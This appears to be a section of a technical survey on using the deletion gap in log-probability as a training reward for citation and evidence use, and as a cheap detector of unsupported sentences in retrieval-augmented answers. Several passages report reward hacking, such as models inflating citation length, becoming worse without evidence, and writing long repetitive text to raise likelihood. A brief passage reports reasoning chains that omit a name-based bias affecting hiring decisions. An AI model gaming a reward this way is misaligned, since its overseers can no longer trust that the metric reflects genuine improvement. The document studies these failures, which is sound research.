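Omissions matter most when the missing factor is what an auditor is looking for. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, and varied only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Some sentences in the chains clearly affected the decision. For example, a remark that the applicant's previous job was more senior pushed the model towards "no". The name affected which kinds of sentence the model wrote, yet chains in such tests almost never mention gender or ethnicity. Deleting the remark about seniority could change the decision, and the gap would correctly show this dependence, but neither the gap nor the text would reveal any influence of the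 name.

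## The gap as a training reward and as a detector of unsupported answers

Some developers now train models to write citations or answers with larger gaps, while others flag sentences with small gaps. Training is a harder test of the measure than flagging, because a model can change in ways that increase the gap without using its evidence any better.

### Choosing citations by removal

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model to cite the sentences behind each statement it makes. Let r be the statement, C the context and E the set of cited sentences. They add two scores:

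drop(E) = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold(E) = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

reward(E) = drop(E) + hold(E) = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The drop is the gap from deleting all the cited sentences together, so it measures counterfactual dependence. The hold comes from keeping only the cited sentences, so it tests whether they are sufficient.

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already wrote citations. They had it generate ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer those citations to its original ones. GPT-4o graded whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The average F1 over five datasets rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone and 79.1 with both. On HotpotQA, selection raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6 using the drop, 67.0 using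 the hold and 68.8 using their sum.

The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them could simply learn to cite more. Chuang and colleagues therefore padded the shorter originals with random nearby sentences. Without this padding, training lowered the HotpotQA score to 60.5, below its value before training, and the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. Even with padding, using 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000 lowered F1 from 71.5 to 64.4 and lengthened citations to 195.2 tokens.

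### Which good citations the reward would penalise

Redundancy gives the reward another reason to favour longer citations. Take the two library pages that each give the opening date, and the railway puzzle, where the answer needs both pages. With the same made-up probabilities as before, the scores in nats are:

| Cited pages | Drop | Hold | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either page is enough: cite one | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
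| Either page is enough: cite both | 3.88 | 0 | 3.88 |
| The answer needs both: cite one | 3.48 | −3.48 | 0 |
| The answer needs both: cite both | 3.88 | 0 | 3.88 |

When the council history gives the date, citing that page alone is enough. But the reward is 3.88 nats lower than for citing both pages, because the website still gives the answer after the council history is removed. If three pages gave the date, even citing two of them would earn a reward close to zero.

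The reward for citing one page is also zero in the railway puzzle, where that citation really is incomplete. Adding the drop and the hold hides the difference between the two cases, as TreeFinder's equal weighting does. If the model remembers the date, the reward is close to zero for almost any citation, so it offers little help in choosing one.

GPT-4o's grades might not expose this problem, because GPT-4o penalises cited sentences that don't support the statement, and a second copy of the date does support it. The improvement in F1 is good evidence that the reward helps choose supporting sentences from the model's own proposals, but weaker evidence that the model used those sentences.

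### Rewarding evidence that a tool returns

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-3D*, use the gap to train a model that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes. The model first gets evidence from a tool, such as a list of objects or their directions from the viewer. Before training with the gap, it answered that a pillow was on a bed with or without the image the tool returned. That answer was right for one room and wrong for another, where the pillow was on a sofa.

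Their reward uses the correct answer, a*, which has L tokens:

evidence gain = (1/L) × [log p(a* | question, request, evidence) − log p(a* | question, request, placeholder)]

The model normally writes out its reasoning between seeing the evidence and answering, but Hu and colleagues leave that reasoning out of both terms of the gap. If they kept it while masking the evidence, it might still contain the answer, making the answer easy to predict without the evidence. If they regenerated it, the two conditions would differ in their reasoning as well as their evidence. Without the reasoning, the gap measures how well the evidence directly supports the correct answer, but not whether the model's actual reasoning used that evidence.

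They train by reinforcement learning, generating several attempts at each question and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. To stop the model from neglecting some tools, they also force a few attempts to use the tools it uses least. The ablation below separates the effects of these changes for one 4-billion-parameter model. Scores are out of 100, and the last column counts an object only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

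| Training | MSQA | Beacon3D, questions | Beacon3D, objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised examples only | 58.1 | 59.6 | 21.2 |
| Rewards for correct answers and format | 62.6 | 61.6 | 22.9 |
| Also reward evidence gain | 63.2 | 62.6 | 25.4 |
| Also force rare tools, without evidence gain | 64.7 | 62.4 | 23.7 |
| Use both additions | 65.7 | 64.5 | 25.7 |

Evidence gain adds 0.6 to 2.5 points to ordinary reinforcement learning, and 1.0 to 2.1 points when the training also forces rare tools. It seems useful, but accounts for a small part of the 7.6-point improvement on MSQA. This ablation tests the reward as a whole, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the reasoning was the right choice.

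In a further test, Hu and colleagues edited the returned evidence so that the correct answer changed. The supervised model's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.4%, while the fully trained model's fell only from 56.8% to 55.9%. This smaller drop is a better sign that the model uses the evidence than a large gap is, because the model had to give the new answer to be correct. But the comparison is with the supervised model, so ordinary reinforcement learning may have produced some of the improvement.

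### A larger gap without better use of evidence

Suppose a model has only partly learned when the Marlow Street library opened. The table shows two ways training could increase the gap for the council history.

| Model | Probability with the history | Probability without it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Uses the history better | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Does worse without the history | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |

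The last model is no better at answering from the history, but its gap is more than four times as large as before. The answer's probability with the history is already so close to 1 that raising it to 1 would add only 0.05 nats to the gap. Training can widen the gap much further by lowering the answer's probability without the history, because that increase has no fixed limit.

Training that lowers the probability of the correct date without the evidence isn't always harmful. If the model says it can't find the date, that may suit a system meant to answer only from documents. If it gives a wrong date, training has made it more fragile. The gap is the same in both cases, so researchers need to check what the model writes without the evidence.

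*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making this check. Its reward is the largest gap from deleting any one supporting document, adjusted for response length. During training, the response's perplexity with all the documents fell at first and then levelled off, while its perplexity without the key document kept rising. Much of the later growth in the gap therefore came from the response becoming less probable without that document.

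However, accuracy without documents stayed about the same during training and ended at 27.9%. Accuracy with documents ended at 83.8%, and the difference between the two grew by about 6 points. The model apparently got better at using documents without losing many of the answers it could already give from memory. This is reassuring, but accuracy can stay the same while the model becomes less confident, and deleting every document isn't the same as deleting one and leaving irrelevant ones.

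The responses may also have changed. Tan and colleagues show that their reward favours mentioning document numbers as well as facts from the documents. "Document 2 gives March 1931" is harder to predict without document 2 than "March 1931", even if the model knows the date equally well. The rising perplexity could therefore partly reflect more references to documents. When the researchers removed the length adjustment, the model learned to write long, repetitive responses that ran to the output limit.

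Models trained on the gap alone scored 0 to 3.6 points higher than models trained on correctness alone on a benchmark designed to separate use of the documents from stored knowledge. The comparison covered two models, with and without written reasoning.

Training on the gap can also make a model much less accurate. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train models to respond differently when most of an image is masked. They add the difference to the quantity that training maximises, so training can directly lower the response's probability under the masked image. With a small weight on the difference, a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9%. Doubling that weight lowered accuracy to 34.4%.

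Larger models and models trained with completely black images collapsed more easily. One collapsed model wrote words unrelated to the question. Penalising uncertain predictions on both the intact and the masked image prevented the collapse at moderate penalty weights, but not at the highest. The researchers also added images of random noise to text-only questions, and their trained models matched or beat the baselines. This is some evidence that the models don't depend on images indiscriminately, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when a needed image is missing.

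### Keeping the scorer out of the training

One safeguard is to calculate the gap with a separate model that training never changes. *Dr. Free* (2026) does this to reward practice questions for search agents. It compares the answer's likelihood given the full evidence with its highest likelihood given any of several incomplete contexts. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed model to measure how much a collection of notes helps predict the correct answer. In both cases, the model in training can't increase its reward by becoming worse at predicting the answer without evidence, because it doesn't supply the probabilities.

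The model being trained may still learn to write text that the fixed scorer overvalues. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives an example in which the reward was the likelihood itself rather than a gap. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, which made them easy to predict.

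CARE-3D is partly protected in a different way, because it scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question. A fall in the no-evidence term therefore cancels out if it affects all attempts equally. The choice of placeholder still matters a lot. Replacing the evidence with random tokens instead of a fixed placeholder lowered the MSQA score from 65.7 to 62.2, and replacing it with another tool's output lowered it to 21.2. This may be because these replacements vary between attempts and so change which one scores highest.

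*Evidence-RL* (2026) instead subtracts the effect of masking other image regions of the same size, and combines the result with a reward for correct answers. The subtraction corrects for general sensitivity to masking, but it wouldn't detect a model that had become worse only when the evidence itself was missing.

### Rewarding dependence only when the model needs to search

If a model already knows an answer, training it to depend on a document may be pointless. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, therefore reward dependence on retrieved text only to the extent that the model needs it. They train two probes on the model's internal vectors. One estimates b, the chance that the model can answer without searching, and the other estimates d, the chance that deleting the retrieved text would change its answer. For correct answers, the rewards are:

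with a search: 1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b), minus 0.02 for searching more than once

without a search: 1 + 0.5 × b

If b is 0.9 and d is 1, a single search earns a reward of 1.06 and a direct answer earns 1.45. If b is 0.1, the search earns 1.54 and the direct answer earns 1.05. The reward thus encourages the model to use documents for unfamiliar questions without training it to rely on them for familiar ones.

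Unlike CARE-3D, Search-G1 keeps the written reasoning when it deletes evidence to train the second probe, so the reasoning could hide some dependence on that evidence. This probably wasn't a large problem on the two datasets checked, where deleting the reasoning as well gave the same label in about 95% of cases. The probes also became unreliable as the model changed. After 150 updates to a 3-billion-parameter model on one dataset, the original dependence probe had an AUROC of 0.589, compared with 0.878 for a refitted probe.

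The researchers evaluated the trained model by replacing the answer in the retrieved documents with a false one. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the 3-billion-parameter Search-G1 model kept its original answer in 3.4% of the tested cases, compared with 4.9% for a model trained mainly on correctness. Search-G1 also answered more questions correctly (45.3% against 35.2%) and searched less often.

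The paper warns that this replacement test is "not a necessary-and-sufficient test of grounding". An unchanged answer suggests weak dependence on the altered fact. A changed answer may mean the model reasoned from the document, copied a nearby name, or failed because the edit disrupted the text. The score improves even if the model switches from a correct answer to an unrelated wrong one.

For that reason, the human audit is more informative. Annotators read 180 correct answers from each method and judged whether the retrieved text supported them. They found no support for 5.0% of Search-G1's answers, compared with 18.3% when training omitted the reward for dependence. The reward seems to help the model find supporting text, though the audit can't show whether the model took its answers from that text.

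Cheng, Ma and colleagues also report that Search-G1 does well on questions it can answer without searching. But they choose those questions separately for each trained model. If training made a model forget some answers, those questions would be left out of its test. The test therefore can't rule out a loss of stored knowledge.

### Flagging unsupported sentences

A detector uses the gap the other way round, treating a small value as a warning. Bouke takes a finished answer and rescores it with the full context, with no context, and with each of five chunks removed in turn. For each sentence, this gives six features:

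- the average gap per token between full and empty context
- the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions in those two conditions
- the largest gap from removing one chunk
- the largest divergence from removing one chunk
- the average gap over all the single-chunk removals
- the average of the two largest single-chunk gaps

The simplest detector uses only the first feature and needs two model runs. Another version is a small classifier trained on all six features plus the sentence's length and perplexity. The table compares both detectors with other methods by AUROC. RAGTruth contains summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions; TofuEval, meeting summaries; and RAGBench, short answers.

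| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between full and empty context | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| All features, length and perplexity | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| A 14-billion-parameter model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

An AUROC of 0.745 means the detector ranks a supported sentence as more suspicious than an unsupported one about a quarter of the time. The detector is useful for deciding what a person should check first, but too unreliable for deleting sentences automatically. Scoring each sentence separately helps, since giving every sentence the gap of its whole answer lowers the AUROC on RAGTruth to 0.690.

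The main argument for the detector is that it needs little compute, but this is true only of its smallest version. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two-run version takes about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, one forty-seventh of what the judge needs, and has an AUROC of 0.717 on RAGTruth. The version that reaches 0.773 uses a 14-billion-parameter model and takes 17,897 billion operations. MiniCheck is more accurate than either and takes only 717 billion. The small detector is therefore most attractive when no suitable fact-checker is available. Adding the six features to MiniCheck or the judge didn't improve either one.

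The detector does worst on short answers, which Bouke attributes partly to facts the scoring model learned in training. About a quarter of the RAGBench cases also had long contexts that had to be truncated.

The detector can also miss an unsupported sentence that fits the topic of the context. Suppose the model adds that the Marlow Street library "soon became popular with local families". No page supports this, but it is more likely in a prompt full of library history than in an empty one, so its gap may be large enough to pass as supported. Conversely, a supported sentence can have a small gap if an earlier sentence in the answer already makes it likely without the evidence. Single-chunk features can also miss support that appears on duplicate pages, because removing one page leaves the other, but the comparison with an empty context removes both.

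### Influence, support and citations

The models that scored these sentences had not written them, so the detector can find unsupported text without showing what the model that wrote it relied on. Finding influential text, finding unsupported sentences and certifying a citation are different tasks, and the same gap can be a good measure for one but not for another.

For example, if a model already knows the library's opening date and the council history confirms it, a gap near zero correctly reflects the history's lack of influence. But a detector would flag the sentence as unsupported, and a citation check would reject a good source. If the newspaper article misleads the model, the large gap accurately measures the article's influence, but both methods would wrongly count the article as support.

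The evidence is strongest for using the gap to find influential text, meaning text whose removal changes the output. ContextCite, for example, successfully found injected instructions. The main exception is redundant text. Bouke's results also justify using the gap as a first check for unsupported sentences that takes little compute, mainly on summaries and other text built from the context.

These results don't justify using the gap to certify citations. The detector also returns the chunk whose removal most lowers a sentence's probability, and three annotators checked these chunks for 120 sentences that the benchmark counted as supported. The chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. That makes it a good place for a reader to start checking, but a citation has to be correct even if no reader checks it. SelfCite's higher grades don't change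 this, because GPT-4o judged whether the citations gave support. A system meant to guarantee correct citations needs a similar check of the cited text's content, whatever the size of the gap.
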